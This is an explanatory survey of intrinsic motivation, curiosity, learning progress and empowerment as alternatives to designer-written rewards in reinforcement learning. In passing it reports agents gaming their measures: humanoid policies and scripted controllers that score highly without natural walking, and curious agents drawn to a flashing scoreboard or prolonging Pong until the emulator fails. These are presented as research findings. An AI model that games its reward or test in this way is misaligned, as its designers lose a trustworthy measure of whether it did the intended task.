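# Open-endedness and intrinsic motivation as escapes from designer-specified tasks

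## What a designer-specified task is and what might replace it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A person nearly always defines that score. Before learning starts, someone chooses a goal and a test of success, which together make up a designer-specified task. The program can then only get better or worse at that task. Since the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber began publishing on artificial curiosity, some researchers have tried to build learners that need no such task. Most of their work falls under intrinsic motivation or open-endedness.

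### One agent, one task

The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* is a simulated game on which students and researchers test learning algorithms. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land on a pad. The program that makes the decisions is the agent. Everything it cannot change at will is the environment, including the spacecraft, with its engines and legs.

At every time step in *Lunar Lander*, the environment gives the agent an observation of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for the craft's angle, one for how fast that angle is changing, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent takes one of four actions, which are to do nothing or to fire the left, right or main engine. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, typically a neural network whose weights start out random. The environment then advances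 one step and returns a new observation and a reward, a single number computed by a formula called the reward function.

| What happens | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| The craft gets closer to the pad, or farther away | up, or down |
| It moves more slowly, or faster | up, or down |
| It tilts | down |
| A leg touches the ground | +10 for each leg |
| A side engine fires | −0.03 per frame |
| The main engine fires | −0.3 per frame |
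| The attempt ends in a crash, or in a safe landing | −100, or +100 |

An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and it counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points. A safe landing on both legs earns about 120. The other 80 must come from a good approach, after subtracting the fuel penalty, and firing the main engine for 200 frames loses 60 points. The agent is trained to maximize the expected sum of rewards. In general, that sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is at most 1 and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The agent flies many episodes, most of them badly at first, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to higher totals more likely.

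Evolutionary search is another way to find a policy. It starts from a population, say a hundred lander policies with different random weights. Each policy flies whole episodes without learning, and its total score is its fitness. Selection keeps the fittest policies, and mutation copies them with small random changes to form the next generation. The population improves even though no single policy does. The formula in the table could equally serve as the fitness function.

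Oleg Klimov, who created the game, and its later maintainers made every choice in that table, and they have kept revising them. The second release added leg contact to what the agent senses, attached points to it and rescaled the whole reward around 200. The next release began counting the energy spent. The last row differs between versions of the documentation. In one, the 100 points are added to the final step's reward, while in another the Farama Foundation has them replace it. The documentation gives no figures for the first three rows because the weights are in the source code.

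Adjusting a reward in this way is normal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed ten papers that train driving agents and asked their authors how they had arrived at their rewards. Eight described the process, and all eight had adjusted the formula by hand until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor (the γ above), ending conditions and time step.

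Rewarding the agent only for a safe landing would match the goal exactly, but a craft that fires its engines at random may almost never land, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing rewards, notes that a reward for success alone can be too rare to learn from, while one for intermediate steps can teach the wrong thing. It also borrows a formula from earlier research that separates the reward used in training from the score used to judge the result. Let R be a reward function, A(R) the agent trained on it, and F the score by which the designer judges that agent. The best reward is the R that maximizes the expected value of F(A(R)). In *Lunar Lander* the difference between R and F is easy to miss because one sum of points serves as both.

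### The bitter lesson and the worry that follows

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation have beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of a problem by a large margin. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping and eventually holds progress back. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods, above all search and learning, that let a system make its own discoveries.

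"The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, draws its cases from computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. People continued to set the task in all four. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search rather than the human chess knowledge its rivals used, but its goal was still to win at chess. The essay does not mention reward functions or training environments, but one can infer from it that if general methods replace hand-built solutions, they may replace hand-built tasks and rewards next.

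The inference looks strong for rewards like the lander's, because much of that formula awards points for following somebody's theory of how to land, which is to come down slowly, stay level and touch with both legs. General methods have already begun to write such formulas. Eureka, a system that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines, asks a language model for eight reward functions for one task, trains a separate policy on each, keeps the best and has the model revise it. In one round, on a simulated robot arm that had to press a button, the policy trained on the best reward succeeded 89% of the time and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Rewards from this kind of search can outperform handwritten ones, which *A Bird's-Eye View* counts as a small bitter lesson of its own. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with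 Large Language Models*, generated the observations as well as the reward.

But the task survives all of this. Both systems choose among candidates by a score that a person attached to the task, so R has become automatic while a person still sets F. Searching harder also makes the choice of F matter more. In one study, simulated humanoid robots had to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Only two people, both authors on the study, rated the policies, but the case does not depend on their judgment. The benchmark was meant to reward walking, yet two hand-scripted controllers, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, earned comparable scores.

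Researchers can either write better tests, with or without a language model's help, or ask whether an agent could learn something worthwhile without any task.

### Two routes out

Intrinsic motivation replaces the designer's reward signal with an intrinsic reward, a score computed from the agent's own experience without reference to a task. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour from whether the standard it applies is its own. An ordinary reinforcement learner evaluates its own behaviour, since it learns from experience which actions lead to reward, but its reward is extrinsic because the standard comes from outside, in the reward function.

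The second half of that definition matters as much as the first. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines intrinsic motivation by the first half alone, as a reward that uses only what the agent observes in its lifetime and no hidden properties of the environment. Taken literally, this would include most of the lander's formula, because position, speed, tilt and leg contact are all among the eight numbers the agent observes. The formula is extrinsic because it refers to a pad. Suppose instead that the agent has a second network that predicts the next eight numbers, and gets a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. That rule would not need rewriting if the pad moved or the lander became a racing car. Belikov's reason to expect that something like this can work is that nature defines no reward function for organisms, so evolution must have given them their own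 preferences.

Prediction is only one possible basis for intrinsic reward. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises a typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan that distinguishes knowledge-based rewards, which depend on how well the agent can model its surroundings, from competence-based rewards, which depend on how well it can do things.

Open-endedness leaves the signal unchanged and replaces the single task with a process that keeps producing new tasks or new behaviours. The idea comes from evolutionary algorithms and from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) argues that complexity alone does not make a system open-ended, because a closed system can be complex too. Chess, for example, has more positions than anyone could visit, but all of them follow from rules that were complete before the first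 game. An open-ended *Lunar Lander* would have to keep producing new terrain, new craft and new things to do with them for as long as it ran.

Open-endedness here means, loosely, the capacity of a process to go on producing things that are new and worth having, without a fixed end point. Novelty alone is not enough, since a random number generator can produce new numbers forever, but it is hard to say what makes something worth having. According to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), early work in artificial life looked for a continual increase in novelty and complexity, and no rigorous definition is yet generally accepted, although a 2024 proposal relies on what an observer finds both novel and learnable.

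Intrinsic motivation is a property of an agent and open-endedness is a property of a process, and either can occur without the other. A lander rewarded for its prediction errors is intrinsically motivated, but because its world is small and closed, it will eventually predict that world quite well and have no more reason to try anything. An evolving population can keep producing new forms indefinitely even though none of its members has an internal reward.

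Open-endedness and intrinsic motivation come together in robots that set their own goals. Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots*, treat the two as one field, whose robots must cope with situations unknown at design time and discover several goals for themselves. Intrinsic motivation drives the robot and is supposed to sustain its open-ended learning. According to *An Embodied Agent Learning Affordances With Intrinsic Motivations*, it gets a robot to acquire knowledge and skills that will be useful only later.

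### Five points of human input

Removing the designer-specified task does not by itself remove the designer's influence. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that in earlier work of both kinds, an engineered signal or generator still defined what counted as progress. Listing the places where a person's choices can enter helps to check this objection case by case. There are five, and *Lunar Lander* has all of them.

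The world consists of the physics, the sensors and the actions. The designers set gravity at −10, turned wind off by default, made fuel infinite and allowed the engines only full thrust or none. The last choice is based on a result in control theory that full throttle or no throttle is optimal. Other features are accidental, such as a documented bug that shifts the side thrusters as the craft turns, so that the force they exert depends on its orientation. Any agent that masters the game has learned to control the craft with this bug.

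The measure is the formula that turns experience into a number, together with the space the formula works in. The lander's measure is its reward table, and the space is mostly those eight numbers plus the engine firings. Two flights that match on all of these are the same for learning, even if a spectator would prefer one of them. Replacing points for landing with points for wrong predictions would change the formula but not the space.

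A filter is a threshold that admits or discards. The rule that ends an episode of *Lunar Lander* is a filter. It stops the episode when the craft crashes, drifts out of view or comes to rest, so the agent never experiences anything beyond the edge of the screen. In the evolutionary version, selection after each generation is also a filter, and the designer has to decide how many policies survive, such as ten or fifty out of a hundred.

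A task also has a judge, whoever decides what is interesting. For *Lunar Lander*, Klimov made that decision once, before any agent existed, by choosing to make a game about landing. With infinite fuel, a craft could hover indefinitely or fly loops, but no row of the table rewards either because nobody had decided they were worth learning.

The verdict is the standard by which researchers call a run a success, here the 200 points. It is easy to confuse with the measure because the lander's points are used for both. The two are separate for the prediction-error lander, which could train for a week without receiving any points for landing. A researcher would still have to judge whether it had done well, perhaps by counting how often it landed intact.

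## Curious agents that play video games without seeing the score

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents like the prediction-error lander in 54 simulated environments with no extrinsic reward. These were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robots, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes. The environment returned only the next screen image, and the agent earned reward when it failed to predict that image. In machine learning, curiosity usually means this kind of intrinsic reward. The team also recorded the game scores, but only to measure how well the agents played.

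### Turning a wrong prediction into a reward

Let aₜ be the agent's action at time step t and xₜ its observation, which here consists of the last four greyscale frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels. Computing the reward for that step takes three operations.

1. An embedding network, written φ, turns the new observation from 28,224 pixel values into a list of 512 numbers, φ(xₜ₊₁).
2. A second network, the forward dynamics model f, receives only the old observation and the action and guesses what that list will be.
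3. The reward is the squared distance between the guess and the actual list: rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Suppose the list has three numbers instead of 512, and the game is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The ball hits a brick, the new screen gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), and the dynamics model had predicted (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.3, so the reward is 0.16 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.25. The dynamics model then trains on this transition. After many similar hits it may predict (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and the reward for the same event is 0.01. By then other events give larger rewards, and the policy shifts towards them.

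The squared error is a special case of surprisal, −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ), which is large when the model gave the outcome a low probability. If the model's prediction is the mean of a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, surprisal equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so both formulas rank events in the same order.

These rewards shrink as the model improves, and their size differs from game to game. Burda and colleagues therefore divided them by a running estimate of how much their discounted sum varied, which let them use almost the same settings everywhere.

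### What the agent should predict

The choice of φ determines which surprises earn reward. If φ leaves the image as it is, the model has to predict every pixel, and small irrelevant details can dominate the error. Burda and colleagues wanted the feature space, meaning the space of lists that φ produces, to be compact, with few numbers and little irrelevant detail, and sufficient, so that nothing important is lost. They also wanted it to be stable, because if φ changes during training, the reward for the same event changes too. None of the four candidates clearly had all three properties.

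| Feature space | Where φ comes from | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No network; the image itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | A network with random weights that never trains | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Variational autoencoder | A network that learns to summarise an image so that another network can rebuild it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | A network that learns to tell, from two successive screens, which action came between them | Yes | Maybe | No |

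Of these, inverse-dynamics features build in the strongest assumption about what matters. To identify the action, the network needs to encode what the agent's actions change, and it may discard everything else. The features could therefore omit a hazard that moves on its own, even though it matters a great deal to a player. Empowerment, a different intrinsic reward, makes influence over the surroundings the goal.

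Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. The autoencoder's features did no better than inverse-dynamics or random features and were somewhat unstable, so the team ran only the latter two on all 48 Atari games. Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more game score than an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games. For most of the training period, the appendix gives 71% and 67%, respectively, for the comparisons with the button-pressing agent.

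The untrained network may have come so close because Atari screens are simple enough for random features to preserve what matters. Learned features seemed to transfer better. After training on the first level of Super Mario Bros., agents with either kind of feature had a head start on the second level, which looks similar. Only the agents with learned inverse-dynamics features had a head start on the third, which has a night-time colour scheme. Two pairs of levels in one game are thin evidence, and the paper calls for more analysis.

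### What the agents learned to do

Beating a random agent is a weak test, and the agents' behaviours are more informative than the percentages. In Super Mario Bros., with 2,048 copies running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, developed something like walking. In a modified version of Pong with one paddle and two balls, the agent learned to reach the balls and hit them.

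In Breakout, an agent can raise its score without being rewarded for it. Each brick that disappears makes the wall more irregular and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and its model predicts well. An agent that maximises prediction error therefore does best by keeping the ball in play and hitting bricks, which also earns points.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a post by two of the researchers, reports that a curious agent playing Pong against the game's built-in opponent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. When one agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they hit a limit of the emulator, the program that runs the old game on a modern computer. The emulator then began cycling through background colours and stopped responding.

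In other games, curiosity had little to do with score. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues attribute such failures either to a score that has little connection with exploration or to inefficient exploration, but they do not establish which explanation applies to which game.

### How the designers' goals got back in

The environment in these experiments supplied neither a reward nor a signal that an episode had ended. The experiments left out the signal deliberately, because an agent can learn to survive from it whether or not its reward has anything to do with curiosity. With the signal, the learning algorithm counts no reward after the episode ends. If an agent receives an average reward of 0.1 per step and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, staying alive is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, compared with 0 for dying.

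In many Atari games, survival is most of the task. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in some of them, such as Breakout. An experimenter who keeps the end-of-episode signal has therefore given the agent much of the designer's goal without writing a reward function. If the rewards were negative, the same signal would teach the agent to die as quickly as possible. The team removed the signal and kept summing future rewards past death, so dying became an ordinary transition from the place where the character died to the start of the game.

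This removed the leak from the learning algorithm, but the agents still avoided dying, because death returned them to opening screens they had seen many times and could predict. A game programmer's decision that death should cost players their progress therefore still affected the agents' behavior. In terms of the five points of human input, the researchers removed a filter from the training procedure, but an equivalent rule remained in the game.

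Burda and colleagues offer a broader explanation for the scores. They suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at arranging a sequence of experiences that draws people onward. New areas lie behind obstacles, so a player who gets past an obstacle sees something new. A reward for novelty therefore leads an agent roughly where the designer wanted the player to go, which is also where the points are.

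The Bowling result fits this explanation. The curious agent outplayed agents trained directly on a version of the score, and OpenAI suspects that it was attracted to the scoreboard's flashing after a strike, which is hard to predict. The description "no extrinsic reward" therefore needs a qualification. The score was never part of the reward formula, but in games that display it, the agent sees it on the screen, and a designer had made Bowling's scoreboard flash to mark a success.

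Still, the paper only suggests this explanation and reports no experiment that would isolate the cause, such as scrambling a game's levels while keeping its physics. The Ant result fits the explanation poorly, because the agent learned a walking gait even though nobody had designed a sequence of levels for that robot and it was free to move in any direction. People did build the Ant's body and track, but a body that can walk provides much weaker guidance than a row of levels. Curiosity probably leads an agent to some skills in any rich enough world it can affect, but how well those skills match a score depends on who built the world.

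### The noisy television

Prediction error has a defect as a reward that a careful choice of games can hide. Suppose a television shows one of two pictures at random whenever the agent presses a button. One picture embeds as (1, 0, 0) and the other as (0, 1, 0). The best possible guess is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is wrong by 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 every time, however long the agent trains. The error for the brick in the earlier example fell from 0.25 to 0.01, so the television gives twice as much reward as the brick at first and fifty times as much later.

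A model that is too small or lacks a piece of information also keeps making errors, even when nothing is truly random.

Burda and colleagues did not observe the problem in their games, so they built a three-dimensional maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. An agent trained on that reward alone did not reach the room in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the room every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although some agents eventually reached the room consistently.

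Inverse-dynamics features should ignore static on a distant screen, because it has nothing to do with the agent's actions. They are a weaker defence when the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then affect the screen. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) point out this weakness, which the experiment exposed, in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*.

The trap also appears in the commercial game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a temple of connected rooms and may need hundreds of correct steps between rewards. Researchers often add "sticky" controls to Atari games, sometimes repeating the last action, to keep agents from memorising a fixed sequence. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state moved back and forth between two rooms. Near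 a doorway, the sticky controls made it impossible to predict whether the agent's next step would take it through. The agent, which also received the game's score as a reward, averaged 400 points, while one trained on the score alone averaged 2,497.

Their remedy, random network distillation, gives the agent a different prediction problem. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list from the same observation. The reward is again the squared error. The same image always produces the same list, so the prediction target is not random. The error is high on unfamiliar images because the second network has not trained on anything like them. Agents trained on both this bonus and the game score averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 4,753 for an average human player. Without any score, one run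 still found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

OpenAI's claim that random network distillation is immune to the noisy television was too strong. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested the method in a maze where the agent carried the television with it and could watch fresh white noise at any time. Agents trained with random network distillation did poorly, probably because every burst of static is a new image. They never run out of unfamiliar images, even though the correct prediction for each one is fixed. Le and colleagues gave the agent a memory of its past surprises and rewarded only surprises that the memory could not reconstruct. This raised the average return by about 25%, to 0.9. An agent with no curiosity reward, and so no incentive to watch the television, reached 0.85.

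### Rewarding improvement instead of error

An older idea is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) wrote that controllers rewarded for prediction errors would concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts of the world, a trap later called the noisy-TV problem. He instead added a network that estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and rewarded the controller for changes in that reliability. In a test world of 100 states that behaved partly at random, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

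Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated the principle in terms of data compression. An observer who finds a regularity needs fewer bits to store what it has seen, and the reward is the number of bits saved. In his example, an agent that always sits in the dark and one that faces a screen of white noise both earn nothing, because neither perfectly predictable nor perfectly unpredictable data can be compressed further. Interest is the rate at which the data become easier to compress. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner brought a similar drive to robotics with Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which pushes a robot towards situations where its learning progress is greatest.

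With the earlier numbers, the reward for the brick is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24 over the period in which the model learns it, and the reward for the television is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Measuring that difference without heavy computation is harder. "Exploration by Random Network Distillation", which proposed a different method, says that rewards based on improvement tended to require a lot of computation and to be difficult to scale.

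Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer a cheaper version called learning progress monitoring. It uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and its error is ε, the logarithm of the mean squared difference. Every N steps the model updates. An error model, g, meanwhile learns from a queue of recent errors to predict how badly the dynamics model would have done before its last update. The reward is the difference:

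rₜ = g(oₜ, aₜ) − εₜ

Here oₜ is the current observation, aₜ is the action, and εₜ is the current model's error in predicting what follows. If the model's typical error on the brick was 0.25 and is now 0.01, the reward is ln 0.25 − ln 0.01, or about 3.2. For the television, the error stays at 0.5, so the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.5 = 0.

Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the current dynamics model directly with a saved copy of the old one, though seemingly simpler, can give a negative result even when the agent has gained information. This cannot happen with the expected error. They also prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. The proof assumes independent observations with normally distributed noise, but successive frames of a video game are hardly independent, so much of the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

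The simplest experiment used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. With learning progress monitoring, rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which predicts how noisy each outcome will be and subtracts that from the error, took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits until then.

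The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no reward except the intrinsic one. Learning progress monitoring reached the most places in both noisy settings, with 1,434 when one wall showed random static and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from places already visited did best, reaching 1,276 places against about 1,269 for learning progress monitoring (calculated from its reported average across the three settings).

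The gap was wider in Mountain Car, a control problem about driving a car in a valley, where the team scored each agent by the share of positions and speeds it had visited.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
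| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning progress lost the least performance when noise was added, but it was already well behind without noise. Its lead over the disagreement method under noise is also smaller than the standard deviation of its own five runs, which was 14.6 points. When the game score was added as a reward in Atari games, it performed best in four of six. It also began scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. These results support using learning progress to guard against noise, though it can perform worse when there is none.

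### What the repair leaves to the designer

With prediction error, researchers had to guess in advance which parts of the screen were distractions and choose a feature space that hid them. Using learning progress avoids this. Hou and colleagues have their model predict the whole image and identify noise by the lack of improvement in its predictions. This helps because researchers cannot list every source of noise in an environment they have not seen.

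The method requires other design decisions instead. The designer must choose the interval over which improvement is measured. The queue of past errors held 100 entries in the maze and 128 in the Atari games, and the agent earns no intrinsic reward until the queue is full. The designer must also choose the scale. Because the formula uses logarithms, cutting an error from 0.25 to 0.01 earns as much as cutting one from 0.0025 to 0.0001, while a plain difference would reward the first a hundred times as much as the second. Neither scale is the correct measure of what knowledge is worth. And because the error is averaged over all pixels, learning what a large wall looks like can earn more reward than learning what a small key does.

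Progress also depends on the learner. A network too small to learn a pattern doesn't improve at predicting it, so it earns no more reward than it would from static. Schmidhuber's framework specifies the objective and explicitly leaves open the choice of predictor and learning algorithm. He argued for building curiosity in because an agent with limited computing time and rare rewards has too little time and feedback to discover from scratch that curiosity is useful. He acknowledged that this assumes a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and so ignores the chance that curiosity does harm.

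The formula rewards an agent for anything it can learn, whether or not it is worth learning. If the television showed pages of a telephone directory instead of static, repeated slowly enough for the network to memorise them, the agent would earn a reward for every page. Later systems that use learning progress to choose an agent's next task, rather than its next action, have the same problem, and some of them use a language model to judge which tasks are worth learning.

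## Empowerment as a reward for keeping options open

An empowerment reward depends on how much an agent could influence what it will later sense, even if it never uses that influence, whereas a curiosity reward depends on what the agent learns. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* because they wanted a utility function that would suit any body in any world, so that designers would not have to write and adjust a new one for every system and task. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open." For example, they noted that Othello players do well to keep many moves available, and that having money, or a high rank among chimpanzees, also widens the choice of what to do next.

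### Counting the futures an agent can choose

The empowerment measure comes from information theory, Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication. A channel takes an input from a sender and delivers an output to a receiver, possibly with errors. Mutual information is how much the receiver learns about the input from the output, on average, measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each input, and channel capacity is the highest mutual information the sender can reach by choosing those frequencies.

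Suppose one button switches a lamp on and another switches it off. If the buttons always work, the capacity is 1 bit. If they have the opposite effect one time in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the lamp flickers regardless of the buttons, the capacity is zero.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as both sender and receiver. The input is a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, and the output is the agent's sensor reading n steps later, Sₜ₊ₙ. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

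E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), where I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ) = Σ p(aⁿ) p(s | aⁿ) log₂ [p(s | aⁿ) / p(s)]

The sum is over all action sequences and readings, and the maximum is over all choices of p(aⁿ), the probability of each sequence. p(s | aⁿ) is the probability that a sequence leads to reading s, and p(s) is the overall probability of that reading. For the noisy television, every press of the button leads to the same random mix of pictures, so p(s | aⁿ) equals p(s), the logarithm of their ratio is 0, and the television adds no empowerment.

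An agent on a large square grid can step in four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. Two steps allow 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences, but away from the edges these lead to only 13 different cells. If the agent chooses sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely, its final position carries log₂ 13, or about 3.7, bits of information about its actions, and this is its two-step empowerment. Choosing all 25 sequences equally often would give only about 3.54 bits, because five of them lead back to the start. In a corner the agent can reach only six cells, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

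An agent that maximises empowerment uses these numbers to compare places, without carrying out the sequences. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, stresses that the agent calculates how much it could affect the world, not how much it does, and then moves to where that figure is highest. From the corner, it might pass through cells with 8, 11 and 12 reachable positions until it is two cells from both walls, where there are 13. After that, no move improves its score unless the world changes.

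### What the early experiments found

Klyubin and colleagues first mapped five-step empowerment around a box on an endless grid. Without the box, empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits, everywhere. The same formula gives as little as 5.86 bits near a box that cannot move, because the box blocks some paths. It gives as much as 7.79 bits near a box that the agent can push, because the agent can then choose the box's final position as well as its own.

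They then changed only the agent's sensor, so that it stopped detecting the pushable box. Empowerment became 5.93 bits everywhere on the map, so the agent no longer had any reason to go near the box.

In a maze of 10 by 10 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, the maximum corresponding to about 85 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although nobody had programmed in a measure of distance. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that a predator would also affect empowerment if all actions had the same effect after death, because empowerment would then drop to zero. They did not run that experiment.

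In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) used empowerment as the fitness function for evolving an agent's body. They placed a signal source on a grid and evolved sensors made of up to 20 sampling points, each sensor reporting which of its points received the strongest signal. Close to the source, the best sensors captured roughly how far the agent had moved from it and gave 4.32 bits of empowerment, the most that 20 distinct readings can carry. Farther away they captured only the direction of the source, and at the farthest position tested they gave 2.81 bits. A second experiment evolved the agent's movements instead, using a fixed sensor whose 16 readings allowed at most 4 bits. Near the source, evolution reached that limit with only four kinds of movement. Far away, it reduced them to two or three.

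These tests show that the measure responds sensibly to walls, objects and distance. But the worlds were small enough to calculate every value exactly, and none of the experiments trained an agent on the reward.

### Estimating empowerment in larger worlds

With five actions, ten steps allow 9,765,625 sequences, and the exact method needs the probability of every reading after each sequence. A video game is harder still because the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute" and describes true empowerment as an ideal that researchers usually approximate.

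Variational methods, which Mohamed and Rezende brought to empowerment in 2015, replace an unknown probability with a neural network's estimate of it. Belikov derives one version from a different way of writing mutual information for a single step:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees its result, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The agent's policy, π, supplies the first. For the second, the designer trains an inverse model, q, to guess the action from two successive observations, as in the inverse-dynamics features of the curious agents. The reward for each step is then

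rₜ = log₂ q(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log₂ π(aₜ | sₜ)

In open space, an agent that picks one of four moves at random receives a reward of log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits, because its new position reveals the move. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was. The inverse model can then only assign each of them a probability of ½, so the reward for those moves is 1 bit. The average reward is 1.5 bits, below the true capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.58, because the random policy chooses the blocked moves too often. A poor inverse model would lower the estimate further. On average the estimate cannot exceed the true value, so an agent can safely increase it as a stand-in for empowerment.

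The single-step version can miss influence that takes longer to appear. In one of Belikov's examples, the agent makes two binary choices and the world then shows whether they differed. Neither choice has a visible effect on its own, so each earns zero reward, but together they control one bit. Continuous actions cause the opposite problem, because empowerment can be infinite if the agent can vary a movement by arbitrarily small amounts and the world has no noise. Without a limit on the size of movements, a policy can also raise its reward by making bigger ones. Designers therefore have to cap the range or add noise.

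### Comparisons with how people explore

Researchers have asked whether people explore as if they valued influence. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, recorded over two billion steps of play by up to seven kinds of agent in Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a tree-chopping task in Minecraft. They shrank each screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels so that they could count repeated situations. For each of 26 pairings of agent and game, they computed three intrinsic measures and the overlap between the screens the agent saw and those human players saw.

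| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (variety of screens seen) | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain (how much the data reveal about the game's rules) | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Of the three measures, empowerment was the weakest guide to human-like play, about level with the game's own score. The comparison favours input entropy, because an agent that sees many different screens is more likely to see the ones people saw. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the most influence an agent could exert, but Matusch and colleagues measured the influence that agents actually exerted in one step. By that measure, the most empowered agent in Breakout was the one pressing buttons at random, because almost every press moves the paddle.

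Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, had 24 adults and 26 children play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a visible score or stated goal. People who unlocked more achievements, such as making tools, also had higher empowerment and higher entropy, a measure of variety. Information gain was not linked to achievements, perhaps because a player can gather information by trying many actions that do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

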